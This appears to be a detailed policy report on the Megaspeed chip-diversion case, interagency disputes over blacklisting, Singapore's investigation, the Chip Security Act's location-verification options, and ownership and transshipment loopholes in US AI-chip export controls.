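To stop much more, Commerce would have had to act in late 2024 or early 2025. BIS could have sent an "is informed" letter to Nvidia and to each of the main server makers without asking any other department. Investigators could reasonably have held back at that stage to avoid alerting Megaspeed, a reason that no longer applied after the June visit.

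### Nvidia's email and the pause

Teter approached the investigators after learning of Jensen Huang's meeting about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony, Alice Huang was also at the meeting, and Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to a Megaspeed lawyer and to Alice Huang, "probably" within days, and shortly afterwards to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

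Teter then emailed the agents on the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some officials thought emailing the agents breached procedure and could taint the case, even though Kessler had told the agents to follow the rules. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause the investigation.

The pause followed the email, but that does not show that the email caused it. The Justice Department may have wanted to protect a future prosecution from the contact, in which case Nvidia slowed the investigation even though no one intended to help the company. Or the department may have wanted only one team questioning witnesses in a criminal case. No named official has said which explanation is correct.

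In their joint statement, the two departments complain of inaccurate reports but don't name the pause as one of them. They say only that Justice took the lead "following" the June check; they know the date but chose not to give it. If Justice took over in July, an email in August cannot have caused the handover, though it could still have caused the pause.

Nvidia's reason for the approach is also disputed. When the committee asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted it made as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility". The two Republican chairmen go further in the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, describing the approach as a response to her request for information about Singapore's investigation. Nvidia may also have had an innocent reason, because a supplier that hears the police are investigating a large customer's chief executive needs to know whether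 to keep selling. But Nvidia could have suspended sales while it found out, and an agent has good reason to refuse a meeting with a lawyer who has just been talking to the company under investigation.

### Who held up the listing

Bessent made the quarrel within the administration public on 13 November, when he told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen". He also told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes", and Commerce did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

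The two secretaries had apparently already argued in private. *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on two unnamed sources, that Bessent pressed Lutnick on the matter in the White House Situation Room on Thursday 5 November, and that Lutnick did not immediately commit to anything. That was three days before the Times reported on the classified memo about Jensen Huang. Bessent therefore raised the matter before the scandal reached its height, although the first spy story had appeared a week earlier.

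Commerce has only one vote on the End-User Review Committee, which adds companies to the restricted list by majority vote, although *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Commerce as the only department with the power to impose the restrictions. Any member can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all the members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal, ultimately to the president.

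On Bessent's account, State, Defense and the Treasury all wanted the listing. (The Trade Representative has no seat.) That is three votes out of five, enough to outvote Commerce and Energy together. There are three likely explanations for why it did not happen:

- The Treasury, which takes part only in some cases, had no vote in this one, which would have left State and Defense with two votes out of four.
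- The other departments grumbled but never made a formal proposal.
- Commerce, which chairs the committee and circulates the proposals, sat on one.

Only the last puts the blame squarely on Lutnick. In the second case, Bessent's colleagues share it.

President Trump has partly supported Bessent. On 16 November he said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", explaining that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China. Lim (2026), in *Trump stands by Duffy and Lutnick after FAA ground stop*, rightly reports this as a defence of Lutnick, but in making it Trump conceded the main point. If he was right, Commerce had a diplomatic reason for the delay, unrelated to the strength of the evidence. He said only "might", however, so he may have been guessing.

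The White House could have settled the matter itself. According to Stanciuc's account of 10 November, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that the company had cut Megaspeed off, so at least one person close to the president had heard of the problem. Public Trust Tracker also records a claim by unnamed sources that officials briefed Trump in October 2025 on a suspected spy's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Trump says he had not heard about it by May 2026. He has not visibly held the delay against Lutnick. *Lutnick stands by Trump's side at TSMC groundbreaking event* (Datoc, 2026) reports that the two stood together on 4 December at a ceremony for the chipmaker TSMC in Arizona.

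Most of these accounts are compatible. "Strictly by the book" describes how Kessler told the agents to treat Nvidia's email, whereas Bessent and Trump were talking about whether to list Megaspeed, a separate decision made at a higher level. The agents may have acted properly while the department's leaders left Megaspeed off the list. Nvidia's claim that it never received a formal warning is also consistent with this, and it reflects worse on Commerce than on Nvidia, since Commerce decides whether to send one.

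The pause is a poor excuse for the delay, though. Justice may have asked Commerce to stop interviewing people, but BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026 while the criminal investigation was still going on. Unless something had changed by then, BIS could have listed the company a year earlier.

Commerce's claim to have been "aggressively enforcing its rules" cannot be true of Megaspeed if Lutnick held back the listing to protect relations with Beijing.

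### Singapore's investigation

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Sending a restricted Nvidia chip from Singapore to China is therefore not in itself a crime under Singapore law, but lying about where servers are going can be. The police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the following month that no foreign government had asked for the investigation.

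The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police could not tell from Singapore's records alone whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, so they needed help from the countries where the servers had come from and ended up.

Singapore's authorities say they got little help. Super Micro gave them limited cooperation, and they raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025. The request that press accounts date to September therefore repeated an earlier one, and it was the first of several to the Justice Department and the FBI. By 12 November 2026, Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

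The joint statement does not answer this complaint. American prosecutors may have stayed silent because they were building their own case. They announced the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder in March 2026, and prosecutors are reluctant to share evidence before an arrest. That would explain their silence in 2025 better than their silence in the eight months since.

The two governments also describe the visit of 24 June 2025 differently. Commerce and Justice call it an "enforcement action" that BIS agents carried out "in conjunction with" Singaporean officers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check by BIS, and says it was how Singapore first learned that the US was interested in Megaspeed. Both accounts can be true if BIS told Singapore of its interest only when it arranged the visit. In that case, Singapore had spent four months investigating the company without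 knowing that Commerce had been investigating it since the year before. That would be a strong example of why C4ADS calls for sustained coordination between BIS and its partners in the region.

On the day of the check, the police interviewed Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, and impounded her passport so that she would remain available. They kept it for eight months, which gave American investigators time to question her again with Singapore's help. No public document shows whether the investigators tried.

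In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, an alternative to prosecution, and barred her from returning. They were not investigating her for espionage.

The police's finding of insufficient evidence counts in her favour, but less can be concluded from it about Megaspeed, because the police reached it without much of the information they had asked for. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the case began. Singapore has shown that it will prosecute this kind of fraud. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four other people and four companies with offences that include lying when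 buying servers.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Singapore agreed in November to continue discussing Megaspeed with Washington. Singapore can obtain the company's books and customs declarations, the US can obtain the suppliers' records, and each government needs what the other can get. Singapore might have stopped some shipments in 2025 if it could have proved that the declarations were false. The US Commerce Department, unlike Singapore, could have imposed an American licence requirement.

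### Who owns Megaspeed

C4ADS wrote in September that Megaspeed's beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. According to Bot Mutiny, the later Entity List rule gives "7Road International" as another name for both Megaspeed and its Thai affiliate. The shared name confirms the connection to 7Road, Megaspeed's former Chinese parent, but it doesn't show who owns the business now, since a company can keep an old name after a sale. The rule also identifies Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, as a Singapore company, but this leaves open who owns Swiftdata.

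Singapore's ministry says Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time of the investigation, and "one of the key controllers". CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes her, in the present tense, as the controlling shareholder. The Straits Times has also written about a Singaporean behind the firm.

Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025 and that its business is "legitimate and lawful". But she could have resigned and kept any shares she owned. It is also unclear how much power she had. The Singapore police found that she had played down her role, whereas Nvidia's lawyer told the White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she made out. They could both be right, because she may have exaggerated her role to impress a supplier and understated it to protect herself in a police interview.

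Her personal shareholding may matter less to the legality of the sales than the companies above Swiftdata in the ownership chain, because the 2023 licensing rule does not depend on where a buyer's shareholders live. If she owned Megaspeed directly, or through a company actually run from Singapore, the sales might not have needed a licence. If the ultimate parent was a company based in Hong Kong or mainland China, they probably needed one, because the US treats Hong Kong as part of China for these purposes. Alibaba's reported loans to Megaspeed don't settle whether a licence was needed, since a lender is not normally a parent company.

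Singapore requires companies to keep a register of the people and companies that control them. The register is not public, but the police can see it, so Singapore's government very probably knows what Megaspeed has declared. The declaration may not be true, especially since the police believe that one of the controllers misled them about her role.

### The records that would show who knew what

Testimony can add little more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says Jensen Huang acknowledged discussing Megaspeed with Teter but could not recall the details. Congress has already demanded some of the documents that could supply the missing information.

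| Record | Who should have it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's no-sell list, with the date of each change, and any notices to server makers | Nvidia | When the block began, and why imports continued |
| BIS reports on the checks of late 2024 and June 2025 | Commerce | Whether BIS had grounds to require licences before most of the chips arrived |
| The emails of August 2025 and Kessler's reply | Commerce and Nvidia | Whether anybody told Nvidia about the case |
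| Justice's request for a pause | Commerce and Justice | Its date, its reason and whether it covered a listing |
| Proposals to list Megaspeed, and the votes on them | The departments on the committee | Whether Commerce blocked a listing |
| Singapore's requests for help and the replies | Both governments | What the US held back |
| The registers of controllers for Megaspeed and Swiftdata | Singapore | The declared owners |

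The committee's papers would be the best evidence for settling the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick. A dated proposal from the Treasury or the State Department that Commerce failed to circulate would prove Bessent's case. If there is no such proposal, the departments that say they had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months never used their power to put it there.

Malaysia may hold a more useful record than any of these. The Malaysian inspection supposedly kept Nvidia's staff from opening Megaspeed's crates. Teter knew of it only through those staff, who had heard of it from Megaspeed, so it may never have happened. If it did, Malaysian officials may have seen inside the crates when Nvidia could not and the American investigation had perhaps already paused.

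## Whether tracking chips would work: the Chip Security Act

American investigators have struggled to check on Nvidia's chips after the sale. In the Super Micro case they allegedly saw dummy servers, and at Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, Nvidia says its own staff could not open the crates. The Chip Security Act is Congress's main attempt to fix this. It would require the Commerce Department to make exporters use a reliable method of showing that a chip has not gone to China or another forbidden destination.

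Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026. The best-known way to track a chip is to time its reply to a signal. The physics is sound, and the method would probably work for large data centres with an internet connection. It would do much less about the universities that buy a few chips at a time from Chinese resellers.

### From May 2025 to the defence bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. By the same deadline, licence holders would have had to start reporting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

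A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, including John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, two of the three chairmen who wrote to Jensen Huang in November 2026. By August 2025 Huizenga was offering a version for that year's NDAA, the annual defence law, that gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days (U.S. House, 2025).

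The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to approve the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder a week earlier had given the bill new urgency.

In June Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text should appear in December (*Basic Problems With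 the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, told reporters that the bill should restrict China's access to advanced American technology (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

The NDAA passes almost every year, so the Act would very probably become law if it were included. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

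### What the Act requires, and who decides

The bill has become slower and looser since Cotton introduced it.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | NDAA amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What chips must have | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations go |
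| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Yes | Yes | Only if Commerce chooses |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Under the June text, Commerce would begin an assessment on the day the Act became law. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and have the final rule in force within a year. If President Trump signed the Act on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. The stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030.

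The June text lists several acceptable methods, including signal-based location checks, periodic on-site audits, and periodic statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. The commerce secretary chooses among them and can vary the requirements by region and company. A new data-centre company in Johor might face both signal checks and audits, while an American cloud company with its own site nearby might only have to sign a statement.

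That flexibility is sensible, but it gives a lot of discretion to a department that the treasury secretary and its own former officials have accused of sitting on chip-smuggling cases. In the June version, Commerce writes the recommendations that limit what it must require, so it could lawfully impose weak checks if it recommended them. The commerce secretary could also waive the requirements after concluding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave a problem with foreign chips that other export powers have not solved. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

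The Act has two limits that matter for the trade C4ADS described. It exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, so it would seem not to cover gaming cards such as the ten RTX 4090s that Shanghai Maritime University wanted. It also applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China.

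### How a delay shows distance

Phones find their position from satellites, but a chip in a metal rack deep inside a building cannot readily do so. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* therefore recommends timing signals instead. (GeoComply sells location checks, so it would benefit from a mandate.)

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites Erich Grunewald, the researcher who estimated the number of licensed H200s in China, on how the verification works. A "landmark" server at a known address sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

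No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 km away. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. These delays can only make the chip look further away than it is.

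That is precise enough for Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs almost 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a genuine reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. Vietnam, which is also in C4ADS's trade records, is harder. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to exclude all of China. Servers in several places would help, since the chip must be within the distance implied by each server's reply time.

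A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 km away or in the next building behind a congested connection. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, but it cannot prove that the chip has been moved elsewhere. A failed check is a reason to test again and then to ask the owner for an explanation.

The calculation also assumes that the reply came from the right chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract the secret key that identifies it. They propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small-scale tests. This is encouraging but far from proof, because even 100 correct answers out of 100 would be compatible with an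 error rate of about 3%, or about 3,000 mistakes across 100,000 chips.

The basic timing method is further along. Transformer reports that companies already use the technology commercially and that developers have demonstrated it for AI security on Nvidia's H100s. A demonstration shows that a chip can give a signed reply and that a server can time it, but it doesn't show how many chips in compliant data centres would fail the check in an ordinary month. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed, somebody would have to investigate 1,000 cases, nearly two for every member of BIS's export control staff.

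### Audits and company statements

Signal checks cost the least per chip covered. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is about $7 for each of the 136,000 units that Megaspeed reportedly imported, although following up failed checks would presumably add to the cost. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found in September 2026 that signal checks would be the most cost-effective option, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

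| Method | Main cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal checks | Software, landmark servers and follow-up | Running chips with a network connection, as often as the server asks | Chips in transit, in storage or offline |
| On-site audits | Trained people at every site | Any chip the auditor can reach, including those in crates | Whatever happens between visits |
| Company statements | Record-keeping | Every chip the company controls | Lies and honest mistakes |

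The gap in the first row is serious. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little while chips are in shipment or in a warehouse, which is when a trader in Vietnam or Malaysia would send them on. A chip that never comes online after delivery would eventually look suspicious, but chips would also stay offline if a company's data centres were merely late.

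An audit can settle such a case without covering every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site are missing, an auditor who picks 300 serial numbers at random from the supplier's records and insists on seeing those chips has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. The auditor must choose the numbers and read them from the chips, not from a label on the case. A signal check would also help, because a dummy server cannot give a signed reply.

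Rehman, who says she has no legal background, makes the best criticism of the audit clause. She points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and a company that knows when the auditors are coming has time to move chips. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rule, but the Act does not oblige it to.

Self-certification suits companies that run their own hardware. Under the June text, an American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of its chips, from operation through repair to disposal. The charges against Super Micro's co-founder suggest that an American headquarters does not guarantee honesty. But a cloud company that operates its own servers could truthfully sign this certificate, while a server maker that sells and ships its machines could not.

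IAPS recommends checking timing first, then using video or a visit if something looks wrong. Most data centres would then avoid most visits. This approach would also have been the most useful with Megaspeed, because signals could have accounted for the running machines while auditors concentrated on the crates.

Sites that stay offline for security need a different method. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether neighbouring machines are still there. The checks can confirm that a group of machines has stayed together but not where the group is, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the audit option protects these sites.

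### Whether Nvidia can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's private reaction to talk of technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny.

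Foster has a stake in whether tracking chips would work, and he says that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster never asked the representatives why the company wasn't using tracking tools voluntarily.

Nvidia's conduct since then supports him. In December 2025 the company announced its Fleet Intelligence software, to let customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Nvidia called it "opt-in" and told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the software became generally available in May 2026 at no cost, with health monitoring and a system integrity check.

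At first Nvidia would not present it as a tool against smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether it could prevent diversion, the company avoided the question, saying that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", "a drop in the bucket" beside China's own computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total.

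About six weeks later, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for GPU rental companies outside the US. According to IANS, the software now verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

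It no longer seems fair to call location checks on Nvidia's chips in connected data centres "infeasible". Calling them "untested" was partly wrong in March and is less accurate now that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. But the association also represents other companies, and a smaller chip designer may have neither Nvidia's software nor its staff.

It is easier to make software that lets an honest customer prove where its chips are than software that catches a customer trying to deceive it. Nvidia's October answer did not make clear which kind Fleet Intelligence is. An outside test against people paid to defeat the software would be better evidence than Foster's recollection or the association's description.

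### Spoofing and security

Nvidia has argued that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It replies that the hardware would need a lot more research, and that software checks are a cheap deterrent in the meantime, particularly for large data-centre projects. This is a good reply, because a smuggler might deceive a server about a few chips but would have to keep doing so for thousands of them, month after month, without a mistake.

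However, the June text makes it difficult to move on to stronger hardware, because it explicitly does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip. This spares Nvidia an expensive redesign, but if the software proved easy to fool, Commerce would need another legal basis for requiring hardware changes.

Nvidia's best-known objection is about security: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and if an enemy learned to use it, American allies could lose their data centres. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but this overstates what the June text does. The text says only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity.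 It leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged and does not stop a company from building a kill switch voluntarily.

Still, the Act doesn't require a kill switch, and tracking can work without one. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia said its own tracking software had none. It is more reasonable to worry about future requirements. The 2025 Senate bill would have required Commerce to study ways of changing how an illegally acquired chip works, which CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes as possible "functionality throttling". The June text drops that study, but Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect.

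Without a kill switch, a chip that fails its check in Shenzhen keeps working. The Act can only punish the people who let it go, by fining them or cutting off their supplies. That should deter a company like Megaspeed, which needed new deliveries for its business, but will hardly deter a trading company set up to handle three shipments and then close.

### Privacy, trust and time

A timing check shows which chip replied and roughly how far away it is, but not what it is computing. IAPS notes that the check is much less precise than satellite positioning, which in this case helps privacy. The greater privacy risk is that the Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which would be valuable to a foreign spy or a business rival. Supporters reply that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. The June text would also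 have Commerce seek comments on how to share the information securely and explain how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help to enforce the controls now and perhaps an international treaty later. She is right that it would be useful, but a complete record would also do the most damage if it were leaked or stolen.

Foreign buyers may dislike chips that Washington can track. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors". Beijing's objection matters because the US now licenses H200 exports to China. The Act covers exports to any foreign country, so it could give Beijing another reason to reject these chips.

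To give other buyers a reason to accept tracking, both the 2025 bill and the June text ask Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with approved mechanisms. A data-centre company in Malaysia, which has needed a licence for advanced chips since November, might well accept a regular signal from a landmark server in return for a faster licence. But Commerce would only have to make recommendations, so looser rules aren't guaranteed.

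Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too slow, and she expects AI to become dangerous before some of them pass. She assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened them. The argument for longer deadlines is that a rushed rule could cause problems, because Commerce needs time to consult engineers, find weaknesses and learn how often the checks fail for innocent reasons. That makes a year defensible, but four years for the stronger mechanisms is much harder to defend, given that Nvidia plans to make its own tracking compulsory before any law requires it.

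Commerce could also write the rule sooner than the deadlines require. BIS can start without the Act by attaching conditions to the licences it now requires for Malaysia and four other countries. It could, for example, require each chip to respond to a landmark server within a week of installation.

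## Whether blacklisting named companies is enough: ownership, transit countries and rented computing

An Entity List entry applies only to the company it names, so a new Megaspeed subsidiary will not be covered even though BIS blacklisted the group in November 2026. General rules can cover companies that BIS has never heard of, but they also restrict many that have done nothing wrong.

Experience since 2023 favours general rules for Chinese-owned buyers and for rented computing, because most of that business was legal and no blacklist covered it. Reselling chips to China through Malaysia, Vietnam or India, by contrast, already broke US law, and the difficulty was catching the people who did it.

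### Two companies in California

Eleven weeks after *Covert Compute*, C4ADS examined the ownership of some of Nvidia's American partners at the request of CBS News. CBS News published the results on 25 November in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). The two companies are RiCloud AI and Aivres, the server maker that The New York Times had written about in September. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) points out.

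RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose and an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to high-end GPUs, software and technical support. C4ADS traced it to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, a Shenzhen company. According to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026), RiCloud has agreed to lease servers with Nvidia chips to a whiskey company in Taiwan for $120 million. That is nearly 200 times the whiskey company's profit last year, which was $609,000.

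A supplier should ask questions about a deal like that. The whiskey company may be moving into data centres with borrowed money, or it may be subletting the servers to someone else, and the figures alone can't show which. CBS also reported that a chief executive had graduated from a Chinese military university, which is much weaker evidence than the lease.

C4ADS linked a third company, Topmost, to a California businessman recently indicted on charges of smuggling GPUs to China. Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker that is an Nvidia partner. In October, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client and said it had already reported that client to the authorities. It is unclear whether the client is Topmost. If 2CRSi's report did lead to the subpoena, that would support pursuing companies one at a time.

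Nvidia needed no licence to sell to RiCloud or Aivres, because a sale from one Californian company to another is not an export. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings. The revenue table that Senators Warren and Wyden have questioned sorts Nvidia's customers by where they are headquartered. If Nvidia uses the subsidiary's headquarters and not the parent's, a Shenzhen company's purchases can appear in the table as American.

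### How Aivres fell outside three ownership rules

BIS put Inspur, the Chinese server maker behind Aivres, on the Entity List in March 2023. According to Asia Times, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit referred to its American distributor as Aivres Systems in a company report that August, having earlier called it Inspur Systems. The unit did not mention Aivres in its next annual report, published in April 2024. BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, but not Aivres.

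Adding Aivres to the list was an obvious remedy, available for almost three years while the company exported billions of dollars' worth of servers, but it may not have been simple. The 2018 export control law, as the Bureau of Industry and Security summarises it, authorises a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is a Californian company. A listing would also restrict exports to Aivres more clearly than it would restrict Nvidia's sales to it inside California, although few suppliers would want to risk making those sales.

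BIS's affiliates rule, which extends a listing to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, would not have covered Aivres either. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held only 33% of Aivres. Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall Technology, a state-owned company, now owns all of Aivres, though they cite no official announcement. China Greatwall is not on the Entity List, so if the commentators are right, Aivres could be entirely Chinese-owned and still fall outside the rule.

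The third rule, the 2023 licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company, would cover a wholly Chinese-owned Aivres if it took delivery in Malaysia, but not in San Jose.

Many exporters were unsure whether this third rule still applied, because in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had reworked the same part of the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS resolved the ambiguity in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, which became widely known in June. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) stresses that the guidance confirmed the 2023 requirement had never lapsed.

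The guidance therefore banned nothing new, but it made it harder for sellers to claim they were confused. That includes claims about deliveries to Megaspeed during that year of doubt, if the company's ultimate parent turns out to be Chinese.

Stricter ownership rules also conflict with diplomatic goals. BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule on 9 November 2026, the day after the Times reported on the classified memo about Jensen Huang. In *China extends pause on US tariffs*, Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times that Beijing extended its own suspension of tariffs, port fees and export controls for two months on the same day. The two sides had held a high-level trade call the previous Friday. The suspension of the rule is plainly part of the trade truce, so whether the rule returns on 10 January may have little to do with chip smuggling.

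### Goods passing through Malaysia, Vietnam and India

The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records are the best-documented example of transshipment. Sending an A100 or H100 on to China needed a US licence throughout.

Getting the chips into the transit country was often legal. The 2023 rule required licences for chips going to three groups of countries. Vietnam was in one of them, so from November 2023 an H100 going there needed a licence even if it was staying in the country. Malaysia and India were in none of them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the licence requirements for the three groups in its November 2026 rule, which makes it less surprising that Vietnam was not among the five countries BIS added by name. India was not among the five either, which is harder to explain because it was outside the three groups.

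For most of the period, local law was not an obstacle to smugglers. Malaysia did not specifically require a permit for American AI chips until July 2025. Exporters now need one and must give the government 30 days' notice before the chips leave or pass through the country. Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade controls in October 2025. India licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses through a control list called SCOMET. Neither Vietnam nor India seems to have a rule specifically for American AI chips.

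Malaysia's rule is the most useful of these because its permit requirement authorises Malaysian customs officers to open crates, which a US blacklist does not. Officers there have since seized servers that smugglers had declared as components. Blacklists also rarely include short-lived trading companies in time.

The new American licence requirement should also help. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters must now identify the buyer to BIS before shipping to these countries, which gives the agency a chance to notice that the buyer is a month-old company with a rented mailbox. Smugglers can respond by using a country that is not on the list, and C4ADS's data show that some have already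 moved chips through India.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese developers that rent Nvidia chips abroad don't need to smuggle them. ByteDance and Alibaba were using the servers that Aivres shipped to Southeast Asia, and Alibaba also rented from Megaspeed. BIS had treated rented computing power as outside its regulations since 2009, so these arrangements were legal as long as the company that received the hardware was not itself Chinese-owned.

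The rule that took effect on 19 November changed this by controlling the chips in data centres with large Chinese customers, instead of the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. A server maker cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign machine, because BIS's usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content no longer applies.

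Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang but does not connect it with C4ADS.

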